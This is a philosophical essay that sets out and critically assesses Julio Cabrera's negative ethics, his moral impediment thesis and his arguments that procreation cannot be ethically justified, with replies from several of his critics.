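# Julio Cabrera's moral impediment argument against procreation

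## What is Cabrera's negative ethics, and how did it develop?

Julio Cabrera is an Argentine philosopher who taught at the University of Brasília until 2014. In the anthology *The essential Cabrera* (2022), he lists his fields of work as logic and language, cinema, philosophy from Latin America, and what he calls negative ethics.

Within negative ethics, Cabrera defends antinatalism, the view that procreation is morally wrong. His most distinctive reason is moral impediment, the claim that nobody can act in the world without harming or manipulating someone at some moment.

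Moral philosophers, including Aristotle, Kant and the utilitarians, usually begin by asking how people should live. In *A Critique of Affirmative Morality* (2014), the English version of a 1996 book, Cabrera asks whether a human life can be moral at all, a question he thinks comes earlier. He argues that anyone who starts from "how should I live?" has already assumed that living is not wrong in itself and that moral problems arise only from how people live. But staying alive may itself be morally problematic, because a person needs room, work and attention, and takes them where other people want them too. For the same reason, he objects to treating birth and suicide as topics in applied ethics. In his view, a philosopher who settles the principles before considering procreation has already answered the question about procreation without noticing.

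Cabrera uses the term "affirmative ethics" for theories that take for granted that living is good and compatible with morality. He plays on two senses of the Spanish word, saying yes and making firm. An affirmative thinker approves of being alive without argument, and also expects philosophy to support life, so any idea that made living harder would have to contain a mistake. In Cabrera's everyday example, a man worries for years about how to be a good father but never asks whether it is good to become one. Cabrera calls this second-degree morality, meaning good conduct within a situation whose own morality nobody has examined. The humane treatment of prisoners is another case, since taking people prisoner already goes against their interests.

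Negative ethics starts with the earlier question. It is negative only by comparison, because Cabrera introduces no new values. He applies ordinary ones, such as not using other people, to living and to giving life. His overview *Between two deaths* (2011) defines it modestly, as an ethics that allows from the outset for a mismatch between life and morality. In the *Critique* he even concedes that someone who answered "no" in advance would be no more radical than the people who answer "yes". In his epilogue to the English edition, however, negative ethics starts from the thesis that life has a negative value, which a reader need not accept in order to accept the question.

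Cabrera goes too far in calling all Kantian, utilitarian, Greek and sceptical ethics "affirmative". The British philosopher R. M. Hare did write about possible people, and Cabrera devotes a chapter to him, criticising him for not being radical enough about what makes a life worth living. Nor does leaving a question out amount to taking a side on it. Someone who writes about how to keep promises, for example, has not claimed that people ought to make them. Still, most moral theories do leave the question out, which is enough reason for Cabrera to raise it.

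Cabrera also needs an account of what morality demands that does not commit him to a whole ethical theory. He uses the minimal ethical articulation (MEA), a demand he finds in all ethical theories, to consider others' interests and not only one's own. For example, a trumpeter whose neighbour gets up at five need not give up the trumpet, but she must take the neighbour's sleep into account. The *Critique* calls this demand the "fundamental ethical articulation" (FEA), though its content has changed more than its name.

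### The structure of a life and what happens in it

Cabrera separates the structural, which belongs to any human life as such, from the intra-worldly, which happens within a particular life. He remarks that if everything a man eats makes him sick, the trouble is probably with his digestion and not with the food. His essay *O que é realmente "ética negativa"?* (2006) gives a gentler illustration, in which someone at a very pleasant party catches sight of his own aged face in a mirror. The party is still just as pleasant, but he has noticed his aging, which is a structural feature of his life.

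The distinction is meant to avoid judging life by adding up its pleasures and subtracting its pains, which gives a different answer for each person, and perhaps for each week. Cabrera calls this the "seesaw vision". His earlier article *Sentido da vida e valor da vida* (2004) had already faulted analytic philosophers for ignoring the difference between the value of life itself and the value of what happens within it. William James, the American pragmatist, had observed that hardship does not usually lessen people's love of life. Cabrera agrees and argues that if a life full of evils does not show that it was bad to be born, a life full of goods does not show that it was good.

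This is a neat reply to James, but Cabrera still has to say which features of life are structural, and his sorting is open to dispute. He counts illness, ageing and decline as structural, but places pleasure among what he calls reactive values, the goods people create within life as a defence against its decay. A critic will object that the capacity for pleasure is just as general as the capacity for pain. Cabrera replies that the two behave differently over time, because pleasure depends on particular things, which time removes, whereas nobody is older one day and younger the next. This seems right about ageing but is less convincing about pain, which comes and goes much as pleasure does. He can say that the constant possibility of pain is structural, but then the constant possibility of pleasure is structural too for most of a life.

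### What he takes from Schopenhauer and Heidegger

Cabrera takes the idea that pain is inherent in life from Arthur Schopenhauer, the nineteenth-century German pessimist. For Schopenhauer, desire begins in a lack, satisfaction removes the lack for a while, and a new desire follows. People blame particular misfortunes for suffering that comes from within them. Cabrera also admires Schopenhauer's willingness to judge the world, which later philosophers preferred only to describe. But he drops Schopenhauer's idealist metaphysics, especially the doctrine that suicide destroys only the appearance of a person and leaves the underlying reality untouched. He replaces it with a "naturalised ontology", a plain description of human beings as creatures that wear out, fall ill and compete for space.

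In *Being and Time*, Martin Heidegger treated death as a direction that a human life has from the beginning, and not only as the event that ends it. Cabrera gives the example of Jean-Paul Sartre, who died in April 1980 through a process that began when he was born. Heidegger insisted that he was describing existence and not evaluating it. Cabrera does not believe him, and points to the irritated tone in which Heidegger writes about existence that has become ordinary and anonymous. Cabrera asks what a being directed toward death is worth. He also brings birth into the analysis, because if a life moves toward death from its first day, whoever starts that life also starts its movement toward death.

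This leads to the concept of terminality, which means that a human life begins to decay and end from birth. Cabrera used to say "mortality", but by 2006 he thought the word misleading because it suggests that the problem is having to die. He objects to the slow and painful wearing away, and says the human condition might be a little better if people simply vanished into the air one day.

### The books, in order

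In Argentina, between 1967 and 1979, Cabrera published on logic and semantics and thought that these questions deserved only literary treatment. One of his stories, "La Oficina de Informes", is about a being who learns what human life is like and chooses not to be born. In Brazil he began to treat the matter as philosophy. He began collecting material in 1982 and later published a small book of aphorisms, *Projeto de ética negativa*, in São Paulo. Cabrera dates the book to 1990 twice and to 1989 once in the *Critique*, but the essays of 2006 and 2011 both give 1989, which is the better date.

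When he wrote the *Projeto*, Cabrera believed that no ethics, affirmative or negative, could be carried out. A student in Brasília called the result a *reductio ad absurdum* of morality. Friedrich Nietzsche had also attacked morality, but in defence of life, whereas Cabrera wanted to follow morality's own demands until they counted against life. *Crítica de la moral afirmativa* (Barcelona, 1996) turns the aphorisms into arguments and sketches how someone who accepted them might go on living. Such a person would always be prepared to die, kill nobody, and practise abstention, the decision on moral grounds not to have children.

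*Porque te amo, não nascerás!* ("Because I love you, you will not be born"), written with Thiago Lenharo di Santis, followed in 2009. By then the South African philosopher David Benatar had published *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), and antinatalism had an English-speaking public that had never heard of Cabrera. Cabrera published the English *Critique* himself in September 2014. It adds a commentary on Benatar and an epilogue summarizing negative ethics to the 1996 text. He had signed the note announcing these additions in 2011. The dates matter when quoting the book because the epilogue was written about fifteen years after the chapters before it.

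The most recent full statement is *Discomfort and Moral Impediment*, which is dated 2019, although its publisher, Cambridge Scholars, lists a release date of 7 December 2018. The Portuguese original, *Mal-estar e moralidade*, was probably published in 2018, the date in the library record, although the English edition gives a 2016 copyright date for the Brazilian press. In this book, Cabrera replaces the older term "moral disqualification" with "moral impediment" and states the PROC thesis, that procreation cannot be ethically justified if harming and manipulating others are wrong. In the title of his chapter in *A moral do começo* (2019), a volume of exchanges by Bensusan and Cabrera with A. M. Wuensch, he stresses that negative ethics goes beyond procreation.

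Cabrera's list of what weighs on a human life also changed. The convenient summary "pain, discouragement and mortality" draws on several texts. In the 2014 epilogue he names pain, boredom and moral disqualification, which is close to the pain, boredom and moral failure he finds in Schopenhauer. According to the *Review of Discomfort and Moral Impediment* (2019), he now distinguishes three "frictions": physical pain, discouragement (the loss of the will to go on) and exposure to the aggression of other people. Discouragement first becomes a named item in 2019. Mortality is on neither list, because the frictions are pressures that arise within terminality.

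### How the minimal demand changed

In the 1996 chapters, the FEA requires a person not to defend only her own interests, and to be ready to act against them when consideration for others requires it. The version in the epilogue is stricter, requiring her to consider other people's interests and not to manipulate or damage anyone. Nearly every act damages somebody a little, so a critic could fairly say that Cabrera had set a minimum standard that nobody would meet.

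The 2019 version is much weaker. Cabrera now defines considering an interest as attending to it and looking for a balance with one's own, after which one may still reject it. The MEA does not by itself forbid getting in other people's way, much less require helping them. It also covers only the interests of people who consider others in turn, so nobody has a duty to respect the projects of a tyrant or a torturer, though Cabrera adds that this does not immediately give anyone a right to kill them. In a footnote, he says he made the change because earlier wordings, which stressed not harming others or even helping them, had met with "countless objections", but he does not say whose. He also says that anyone who finds the demand problematic here must find it problematic in the usual European theories as well, because he took it from them.

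The new demand for consideration is easier to accept and, for the same reason, easier to obey. This is a problem for Cabrera, who wants to show that nobody can live up to it. A trumpeter who honestly weighs her neighbour's sleep and then plays for ten minutes has met the demand. Cabrera reintroduces harm and manipulation by adding that, where everyone involved observes the MEA, the duties not to harm and to respect autonomy become imperative. The 2019 book's case for moral impediment therefore depends much more on this conditional claim than on the demand for consideration alone.

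The reciprocity clause raises two problems of its own. The first is that everybody sometimes fails to consider others, which might seem to leave no one with a claim to consideration. Cabrera can answer this, because he means to exclude only the openly dishonest, not everyone who ever falls short. The second problem, which is harder to answer, concerns infants. He restricts the MEA to human beings on the ground that nobody can expect animals to consider our interests. But nobody can expect this of a newborn either, or of a child not yet conceived, on whose behalf he argues against procreation. The obvious fix is to say that people lose their claim by refusing consideration to others, which a baby has not done. But animals have not done this either, so Cabrera would need another reason to exclude them.

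## Why does Cabrera think nobody can live without harming or manipulating others?

Cabrera has two main arguments for moral impediment. His 1996 argument starts with physical pain, which can leave a person unable to think of anybody else. His 2019 argument starts with the things people do to make life bearable, such as working, loving and believing, and with how these harm other people. The later argument is better because it is about harming others, whereas the earlier one is mostly about losing the capacity to care about them.

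### The argument from pain

In the second part of the *Critique*, Cabrera argues roughly as follows:

1. Morality asks a person to be ready to act against her own interests when other people's interests require it.
2. Intense physical pain of her own takes this readiness away.
3. Every human life faces the threat of such pain, through illness if not through violence.
4. Space and time are scarce, so people get in one another's way even when nobody is in pain.
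5. The human situation therefore impedes people morally, however they choose to live.

Cabrera illustrates the second premise mainly with the torture in George Orwell's *1984*. He thinks anyone in enough pain will lie, betray others and renounce the people they love, so the torturer only has to raise the voltage. Nobody in that state can practise Kantian, utilitarian or even Stoic ethics. He cites Hannah Arendt, who called great physical pain the most private experience and the hardest to communicate. He concludes that escaping such pain is not merely selfish, because it restores people's ability to act morally.

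The second premise is hard to test because Cabrera measures the intensity of pain by what each person can stand, and he says that all apparent counterexamples involve pain that was not extreme. On this view, if a prisoner dies without naming anyone, the torturers never reached his limit. This makes the premise close to true by definition, so the argument depends more on the third premise, and on whether every life really does include pain beyond what that person can bear.

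Cabrera grants that a better civilisation might abolish torture, or even all aggression, but he says people would still fall ill, and illness can hurt as much as torture. Many people, though, die without ever suffering pain that drives out all thought of others. Cabrera therefore adds that the mere possibility of intense pain already brings "a certain minimum level of moral disqualification" ("moral disqualification" was his term at the time for impediment).

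This step fails because someone who would betray her friends under torture doesn't necessarily betray them in ordinary life. In Orwell's Nineteen Eighty-Four, Winston Smith tells his torturer everything he knows about Julia under the pain dial but goes on loving her. He turns on her only when the torturer holds a cage of rats to his face. This helps Cabrera by showing that fear, like pain, can make people betray others, but Winston fears something seconds away. Everyone knows that bodies are fragile, and most people manage to be considerate anyway.

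Losing the capacity for morality also doesn't amount to harming anyone. Cabrera's other example is a terminally ill patient tied to a hospital bed, who may be unable to think of others but does them no harm. The claim that everyone harms others therefore has to rest on the fourth premise. Cabrera argues that people are "situationally bad" because they all need room and time and there is never enough of either, not because they are evil by nature or corrupted by particular circumstances. In ordinary life they can be decent as long as they can postpone their conflicts. This is plausible, but in 1996 he conveys it mostly through images of crowding and says little about how ordinary activity ends up hurting people.

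### The argument from reactive values

The 2019 book tries to explain this. Its argument has five steps:

1. A human life is terminal: it decays from birth and may end at any time.
2. Three frictions accompany the decay: pain, discouragement and exposure to other people's aggression.
3. To go on living under these frictions, people must keep creating reactive values.
4. They do so in a web of actions where everyone else is doing the same, and nobody can take account of all the people her actions affect.
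5. So nobody can act in the world without harming or manipulating someone at some moment.

Cabrera restates the distinction between the structural and the intra-worldly using the two Spanish verbs for "to be". *Ser* is for what something is by nature or lastingly, and *estar* is for the state it happens to be in. Terminality belongs to the *ser* of a life. Falling in love, finding work and getting well belong to *estar*, as do all the positive values. The grammar only illustrates the distinction, since Spanish uses *estar* even for being dead. Myles Casey, who wrote the *Review of Discomfort and Moral Impediment*, finds Cabrera's distinction hard to tell apart from Heidegger's between being and beings, despite Cabrera's denials.

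According to the third step, people have no choice about creating values. Cabrera (2011) had already argued in *A ética negativa diante do culturalismo* that we disappear if we create no values, and that even the best values have victims. The Brazilian philosopher José Maurício de Carvalho had listed the pyramids among humanity's marvels and religious wars among its shames. Cabrera replied that the pyramids were no less barbarous than the wars, since rulers forced slaves to build them. Egyptologists now tend to think that conscripts did much of the work, but this barely weakens the example because conscripts were also forced to work. Cabrera does not accuse the Egyptians of malice. He thinks they needed the values that the pyramids stood for and crushed other people in meeting that need.

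In his 2019 book, Cabrera uses self-esteem to explain why people harm each other in daily life. He describes people as mechanisms that constantly try to give themselves value and need others to confirm it. When two people meet, each is likely to wound the other's self-regard, for example by preferring someone else's company or poems. He writes that it is "very difficult to avoid the risk" of this, which seems right, but his argument requires that it be impossible.

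Cabrera argues that every action joins a web of other people's actions, so no one can consider the feelings, interests and projects of everybody it affects. This web is also why calling people morally impeded does not mean blaming them. Many wrongs are reactions to earlier impediments, and anyone who judges one act in isolation will misread it. A clerk who snaps at a customer, for example, may be reacting to mistreatment by his manager. Cabrera distinguishes three kinds of moral impediment, and uses the label "actively consenting" for openly dishonest people, who do nothing to balance their interests with anyone else's. The label implies that other people can be morally impeded without consenting to it.

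### Two applicants for one job

Suppose Ana and Bruno apply for the same job as a school librarian. Both are honest, both have been out of work for months, and both need the wage and need to feel useful. Ana gets the job. Bruno goes home discouraged and is short with his daughter, who has done nothing wrong. Ana meant him no harm, but her success helped cause a bad evening in a family she has never met. If she had withdrawn for his sake, her own children would have suffered.

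Much of life is like this, and Cabrera is right that good intentions do not prevent such effects. But the example shows only that no choice of Ana's is best for everyone, not that every choice harms someone. Apart from his disappointment, Bruno is no worse off than he was that morning, and Ana did not override any claim he had to the job. If his disappointment counts as a harm, so does every loss in a fair competition, and a general duty not to harm people becomes much less plausible. The example gives even less reason to think that Ana must manipulate someone. She would be doing so if she flattered the head teacher or hinted that Bruno drinks, but she can get through the interview without doing either.

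Much of what people do involves no competition. When Ana tells a stranger the time or sings her daughter to sleep, nobody loses anything significant. Cabrera's definition allows for this, because it refers to harming someone "at some given moment" and explicitly not to harming everyone at every moment. But by Casey's account, he ends the argument by calling impediment necessary for all actions within life. If this means that each act harms someone, it does not follow from the definition, which requires only that each person harms someone at some time. Perhaps Cabrera means only that any kind of action can cause harm, as when a lullaby wakes the neighbours. His argument would be stronger if he claimed only that nobody lives a whole life without harming someone.

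That claim is nearly certain, since hardly anyone reaches old age without having hurt somebody. But it could be true for two different reasons. A typist can avoid any particular mistake in a long manuscript, but not all of them. A driver whose brakes have failed, with people on both sides of the road, cannot avoid hitting someone. Much of the harm in an ordinary life, such as an unkind remark or a forgotten promise, resembles the typist's mistakes. Cabrera, however, describes the human situation in general as being like the driver's, with no way to act without doing wrong.

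### If morality asks only for consideration

The 2019 version of the MEA makes Cabrera's claim harder to defend, because Ana can satisfy it by thinking about the other applicants, deciding that her need is as great as theirs, and applying. She would fail if the MEA required her to consider everyone her actions might ever affect, including Bruno's daughter, but few moral philosophers require that.

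Cabrera does hold that people who all observe the MEA must also avoid harming one another. But when he describes failing to do this, he mentions "damages to others that could be avoided". If the impediment argument is right, Bruno's disappointment could be avoided only by disappointing Ana, if at all. Showing that some harm is unavoidable therefore weakens Cabrera's grounds for counting it as a breach of the demand. He can still say that people who live among others will hurt some of them, however considerate they are. That is a serious claim about human life, but it does not mean that nobody can be moral.

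### Asking for the impossible

Many philosophers hold that "ought" implies "can", meaning that a person has a duty only if she can fulfil it. They will say that if some harm is unavoidable, nobody has a duty to avoid it, so nobody fails in a duty by causing it. Cabrera partly agrees. In the *Critique*, he refuses to condemn someone who betrays a friend under torture, though he still regards betrayal as wrong in general. He places this case at a "post-moral" level, where moral standards exist but the person cannot act on them.

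Cabrera could add that inability does not always cancel a demand, since a bankrupt still owes the money he cannot pay. The comparison works when someone has a particular claim, as the betrayed friend does, but not for Bruno, to whom Ana owed nothing. Even in the friend's case, the fault lies with the situation and the torturer, so it is fair to call the person who breaks "impeded" only if the word carries no reproach.

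A related complaint is that Cabrera relies on morality to show that morality is impossible. This is not a contradiction, because people can be judged by a standard that none of them meets. In the 2019 book, Cabrera explains that he deliberately keeps the traditional idea of ethics to find out whether ethics in that sense is possible.

The student in Brasília who spoke of a *reductio ad absurdum* of morality had found a better objection. Cabrera half accepts the label. In the foreword to the *Critique*, he calls negative ethics a counterproof, "perhaps ad absurdum", of Nietzsche's view that life is essentially immoral. But a *reductio* shows only that certain premises cannot all be true, not which one to drop. Cabrera holds that morality forbids harm and that living requires it, so he drops the belief that living is morally acceptable. A reader may just as reasonably conclude that a morality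 no human could follow must have been badly stated. Cabrera can answer that he took the demand from his critics' own theories. But those theories mostly forbid only wrongful or avoidable harm, and limiting the demand to such harm removes the contradiction.

### The exchange in *Philósophos*

In 2004 the journal *Philósophos* published an article by Cabrera on the meaning and value of life, together with a reply by Paulo Roberto Margutti Pinto of the Federal University of Minas Gerais. Margutti agrees that decay, illness and death have negative value, but objects that Cabrera counts only half of what he describes. Margutti argues that people also build things to resist decay, and that each further second of life is a victory over death as well as a painful struggle. He also accuses Cabrera of ignoring mystical experience, in which Schopenhauer, the Buddha and Wittgenstein all saw a way out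 of suffering. Finally, he asks why most people seem content to live if life is so bad, and thinks this may be the weakest point in Cabrera's position.

In *O imenso sentido do que não tem nenhum valor*, Cabrera (2006) answers that he never denied the greatness of what people build, only its power to change life's terminal structure. He points out that it makes no sense to say that some births lead to death and others do not. He regards mystical union as the most luxurious reaction to terminality, and asks why people who insist on reason when they pay for their shopping suspend it when they think about death. On contentment, he argues that people can say yes to something bad, and that they cover up that structure with enough pleasant things to be able to go on.

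Cabrera's reply about contentment is too convenient, because if despair is evidence that life is bad and contentment is evidence that people hide this from themselves, nothing anyone feels could count against him. But most of this dispute is about the value of life, and even if he is wrong about that, his case for moral impediment could still stand, because joyful people can hurt others too.

In his remarks on asceticism, Margutti notes that Schopenhauer and the Buddha treated the same painful condition as something people can overcome with effort. An ascetic who wants little and needs nobody's admiration would compete with others much less, so the pressure to create values at other people's expense may vary more than Cabrera allows. In Margutti's summary of the 2004 article, Cabrera also grants that people could do other things with their mortality but do not. If the summary is fair, the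 article describes a common failing, whereas the books before and after it describe an impossibility.

### Nature, culture and the source of values

Both arguments assume that decay and scarcity still govern how people behave. The Brazilian culturalists, a school influenced by Kant, hold instead that human beings rise above nature by freely creating values. Tobias Barreto, the nineteenth-century thinker on whom they draw, said that it is natural for slavery to exist and cultural for it not to exist. In his 2011 essay, Cabrera replies that culture can also do harm. He argues that Nazism was a work of culture, because nature could not have produced the Third Reich any more than it could have produced Mozart's symphonies. When someone objected at a conference that culturalism includes respect for the human person, he answered that totalitarians also have a lofty idea of the person, which few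 people meet. In the *Critique* he had already doubted that ethics could be separated from birth, ageing and metabolism.

Cabrera is right that culture has not freed anyone from having a body. But Nazism does not show that every cultural achievement has victims, and some achievements make other people's success easier to bear. With unemployment insurance, for instance, Bruno may have a bad evening without losing his home. Cabrera can accept this, because moral impediment requires only that everyone does some harm to others over a whole life.

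Casey's own objection concerns where values come from. If the structure of life contains only decay and friction, each person has to create values out of nothing, and Casey does not see how creatures with no built-in relation to value could do that. The likeliest source is the desire to live, which Cabrera dismisses as an animal impulse. But if this desire makes things matter to people, then valuing belongs to the *ser* of a human life, and the structure of that life is hardly valueless.

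Cabrera addressed a similar idea in 2011, when he discussed the Brazilian philosopher Miguel Reale, who held that the person is the source of all other values. Cabrera says that a source of values can produce monstrous ones, and that good products do not make their source good, just as a candle does not become sacred because someone writes a sacred book by its light. This answers Reale but only partly answers Casey, who claims that the capacity to value is structural, whatever it may be worth. Cabrera should accept this claim, since according to Casey the 2019 book already lists the ability to create values as part of terminality. Accepting it makes it harder for him to say that the structure of life is wholly adverse, but it does not weaken the case for moral impediment, because the need to create values can set people against one another even if that need is itself good.

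## How does Cabrera get from moral impediment to the wrongness of having children?

The PROC thesis of 2019 is that if it is wrong to harm or manipulate people, then nobody can ethically justify having a child, even by accident. According to Casey, Cabrera finds both prohibitions in traditional ethics and reads the one against harm broadly, so that it also forbids putting someone in a situation where they might be harmed. He needs the broad reading because conceiving a child does not hurt it, but starts a life in which pain will come later.

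Cabrera gives one argument for each demand. Moral impediment belongs to the argument from harm, where it is one reason out of three.

### The argument from manipulation

The first argument goes roughly like this:

1. Nobody should use other people as means to their own ends.
2. Parents have children for their own sake, to enjoy parenthood and to give value to lives that are running down.
3. They cannot do it for the child's sake, because no child exists to benefit until they act.
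4. So they use the child, and they could have avoided this by abstaining.

Much of this is already in the *Critique*. Kant held that nobody may treat a person, even himself, as a mere means of escaping hardship and boredom, and Cabrera asks why parents may use a child's life for that purpose. Borrowing from Hegel, he adds that parents look to their children for recognition but don't get it, because children become people in their own right by opposing them.

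Cabrera also thinks this manipulation is worse than the ordinary kind. In his 2011 overview, he calls it radical because it affects a person's being, not only some of her features. In a note in the *Critique*, he compares children with works of art. Moralists worry that a novel or film may have a bad influence on its audience, but a novelist only influences minds that already exist, whereas parents create one. Parents who promise to leave the child in "total freedom" have still made the main decision for her, which is that she will exist.

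Cabrera and di Santis (2009), in *Porque te amo, não nascerás!*, use a pair of conversations to show how casually people do this. In the first, couples discuss how many children they want, whether they can afford them and whether a boy and a girl would be nicest. The second is almost word for word the same, but about cars. The page is funny and uncomfortable, but it only shows how people talk, and people can say they "have" someone, such as a dentist, without seeing that person as a possession.

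### The argument from harm

Casey summarizes the argument from harm as three reasons why birth harms the child. Life is terminal, so being born is a structural disadvantage. People fleeing this terminality inevitably harm others to survive. Nothing guarantees that a person will create the values that make life bearable, and many people fail to.

The second reason relies on moral impediment, and it is not obvious how it shows harm to the child. Suppose a girl grows up and hurts some of the people around her, as Cabrera thinks everyone does. Those people have the most direct complaint, but Cabrera means that her parents have also wronged her. In the *Critique* he says that giving birth to someone limits her ethically, because she will always have to expand at somebody's expense, and in 2011 he calls the newborn "ethically blocked".

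It would be bad for a person to be unable to avoid doing wrong. But if she cannot avoid the harm she causes, it is doubtful that she does wrong by causing it, and her parents then seem to have inflicted nothing on her beyond some occasions for regret. Ana, who got the librarian's job that Bruno wanted, may feel sorry for him, but she is unlikely to blame her parents for putting her in a position to get it.

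The other people's complaint does not depend on blame, because harm hurts them no matter who caused it. But the girl will also help people, perhaps more than she hurts them. Cabrera can't say that the harm outweighs the help, because he objects to judging life by adding up goods and evils.

In the preface to the 2019 book, Cabrera says that the "crucial argument" is the one from manipulation. He uses the discomfort of life, which includes moral impediment as well as pain, to answer people who say that manipulating a child is acceptable because life is such a valuable gift. A gift looks less generous if it brings decay and its owner can enjoy it only by doing some harm to others.

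Cabrera's argument against procreation depends less on moral impediment than the book's title suggests. Without it, he could still argue that parents use their children and that pain and decay spoil the gift of life. Moral impediment adds that the good things in a child's life have a moral drawback, which matters most to a reader who thinks those good things outweigh the pain.

### Strong children and loving parents

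Some parents expect their child to cope well with life's difficulties. In the *Critique*, Cabrera compares them to someone who sends a colleague into danger and defends himself by saying that the man is strong and can look after himself. Anyone would reply that the colleague's strength is irrelevant, because the sender knew the post was painful and didn't have to send him. Cabrera thinks the parents are harder to defend, since the colleague can at least see the danger and run away.

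The analogy shows that a person's resilience does not excuse exposing him to danger. But the post it describes offers only danger, and the colleague was safe at home before he left. If the post were a remote hospital with hard nights, good company and grateful patients, sending him there without asking would still be high-handed, but mainly because he could have been asked. Parents cannot ask a child before conceiving him, and he was not somewhere safe beforehand.

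Another defence is that nobody can know how a child will fare. Cabrera agrees that parents can't know whether she will like travelling or studying classical languages. But he says they do know that she will age and lose people she loves, that people who love her will lose her, and that whatever she builds will eventually be lost. This is a good answer to anyone who pleads ignorance, but parents know just as well that she will almost certainly laugh, make friends and enjoy her food. Cabrera leaves these out because he counts them as reactive, so his answer will only satisfy readers who accept that classification.

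Cabrera denies that procreation is justified because people do it out of love, just as he denies that killing is wrong because people do it out of hate. People owe consideration even to strangers they don't love, he argues, and love can lead them to break moral rules. He is also suspicious of wanting a child in order to look after it, because he thinks it makes sense to care for someone who already exists but not to create someone to care for. He and di Santis dedicate the 2009 book to their "beloved children" and present the fact that these children were not born as proof of how much they love them.

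Cabrera is right that a loving motive does not justify an act. A father who reads his son's letters out of love still invades his son's privacy. But love is relevant to the charge of manipulation, because that charge is partly about how the parents regard the child.

### Harming someone who does not exist yet

Both arguments concern a child who does not exist when her parents decide to have her. This raises the non-identity problem, in which an act that seems to harm someone is also the reason she exists.

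Gardner (2014) explains the non-identity problem with two cases. Someone caused Alex's poor health. Billy's health is equally poor, but his mother, Barbara, chose to have a child who would be in poor health. Alex would otherwise have been healthier, whereas Billy would not have existed, because Barbara would have had a different child or none. Many philosophers hold that an act harms a person only if it leaves her worse off, in at least one way, than she would have been without it. By that standard, somebody harmed Alex but nobody harmed Billy.

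Cabrera faces a harder version of the problem because he compares existing with never existing. A person who never exists is not well off or badly off, so it is unclear how birth could make anyone worse off. At times he writes as if the unborn were doing well somewhere, although they do not exist anywhere. The *Critique* asks why anyone should disturb someone who is already placed in non-being, and the blurb of the 2009 book recommends keeping the innocent in its "privileged and safe place".

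Cabrera does not need this picture, because it seems possible to harm a person by creating her. If a couple conceived a child knowing that it would live for one week in constant pain, most people would say that they had done something terrible to the child, even though no better life was available to it. But this case is easy to judge because the week contains only pain. To extend the verdict to an ordinary life, Cabrera has to show that the good things in that life do not make up for the bad ones, which reopens the dispute about the value of life.

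The argument from manipulation has a similar difficulty. A swindler manipulates his victim by bypassing her judgement, but before conception there is no judgement to bypass. Cabrera thinks this helplessness makes the manipulation total, though it could equally mean that no manipulation has happened yet.

In 2009 Cabrera tried to fill the gap by also arguing that procreation disrespects the "reconstructed autonomy" of the unborn, presumably what they would choose if they could. *On the Consent-Based Argument for Anti-Natalism* surveys replies to a related complaint, that parents impose life's harms without consent. Some philosophers say that parents may act paternalistically for their children, others that they can normally infer consent, and others that they can compensate a child for the harms. The second reply is awkward for Cabrera because most people who can answer seem content to have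 been born. He discounts their answer as self-protection, but then he also needs to explain how anyone could reconstruct the choice of a person who has never had an opinion.

### Merely as a means

Kant forbade using people merely as means, with no regard for their own ends. He allowed people to use one another in other ways, as a passenger uses a taxi driver. Cabrera therefore needs to show that parents use their children merely as means.

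Weinberg (2015), in *The Risk of a Lifetime*, accepts a surprising amount of Cabrera's case. Weinberg argues that procreation is a risk people impose on children to enrich their own lives as parents, rather than a gift, yet holds that it may be permissible. This position is more believable than Cabrera's, because people who want to be parents usually also want the child to do well.

Parents also make many decisions for existing children partly for the parents' own sake. A mother who takes a job abroad uproots her small son without his consent. People judge her by whether the move was reasonable for him and whether she helps him settle, and few would say she used him merely as a means. Cabrera would object that her son already existed, and that caring for a child one has created is only second-degree morality, which cannot make up for having created him. But that assumes procreation is wrong,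 which the argument was supposed to prove.

The argument is strongest against parents who actually want a child as a tool, such as an heir or a farmhand, and weakest for unplanned births, which the PROC thesis also covers. A couple whose contraception failed did not conceive the child for any purpose. Cabrera also cannot easily say that they should have ended the pregnancy, because he argues against abortion in the same book. He could call them careless, but that objection is about risk and so belongs to the argument from harm.

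Both demands also assume the reciprocity that the MEA requires, so newborns have no obvious claim to consideration. The best solution is probably to say that parents owe consideration to the person the child will become, who will normally be able to return it. This would also explain why Cabrera includes babies and excludes animals. But it would exclude children with disabilities so severe that they will never be able to consider anyone's interests, and a critic of procreation would presumably want to protect these children most of all.

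### From "problematic" to unjustifiable

Cabrera's conclusion has varied. In the 1996 chapter, he says that a birth "can be seen" as a moral transgression of the most fundamental kind. In the epilogue to the 2014 edition, he is milder, calling procreation morally problematic and, in many cases, "simply irresponsible". He adds that even careful parents can give a child little more than the ability to defend herself. In his part of the 2009 book, he says that only an ethical justification is ruled out, and that there are plenty of other justifications for procreating, "and for killing". By 2019, he holds that procreation cannot be ethically justified at all.

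The difference matters because something problematic may still be right if there are strong enough reasons for it. Risking a bad outcome for someone else usually calls for caution rather than complete abstention, as with driving. The argument from harm therefore better supports the conclusion that procreation is problematic than the conclusion that it is wrong. The argument from manipulation would support the stronger conclusion if it worked, which may be why Cabrera now puts it first.

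Moral impediment makes the stronger conclusion harder to reach. If nobody can live without harming or manipulating someone, then procreation shares this problem with ordinary acts such as applying for a job. Abstaining from procreation also hurts people. For example, a woman who decides against children may disappoint her husband, who badly wants them, and his mother.

In the *Critique*, Cabrera answers that parents cannot avoid manipulating a child once they have one, but they could have chosen not to have one. This is his best reply, because some of the harm people do comes from eating, working and taking up room, which they must do to stay alive, whereas they don't need to have children to stay alive. Casey reports that Cabrera counts procreation among the most powerful ways of creating value against one's own decay, but people without children evidently find other ways.

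However, this reply creates a problem for Cabrera. If the husband's disappointment is a harm, then abstaining from procreation also harms someone, and Cabrera has to show that this is the lesser harm. If the husband's disappointment is not a harm, because he had no claim to a child, then neither was Bruno's disappointment about the job, and Cabrera loses much of his everyday evidence for moral impediment. In either case, the argument against procreation depends on parents being able to avoid it and on how much is at stake for the child, since moral impediment alone does not distinguish procreation from anything else people do.

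### Hilan Bensusan and the people already here

*A moral do começo* (Bensusan, Cabrera and Wuensch, 2019) includes an exchange of twelve letters in which Hilan Bensusan, a philosopher at the University of Brasília, presses Cabrera on whom his ethics is for. Bensusan starts his first letter from the question of whether it is better for something to exist than nothing. Put that way, the question is about any being at all and ignores the differences between beings. Bensusan takes from Leibniz the idea that things exist only in worlds, together with other things, so that to exist is to coexist. Deciding whether someone should exist therefore also involves the others in that world. For example, a couple thinking about a second child are also making a decision about the first.

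Cabrera can hardly deny this, since moral impediment is itself a claim about coexistence. The disagreement is about who comes first. The letters call the child who does not yet exist the *outrinho*, or "little other", and Cabrera claims "moral primacy" for it in the title of his second letter. Its primacy over people who already exist and have needs is hard to defend. Parents have a reason to be careful on the little other's behalf because it cannot speak for itself, but if they abstain from having a child, there is no little other whom they have protected.

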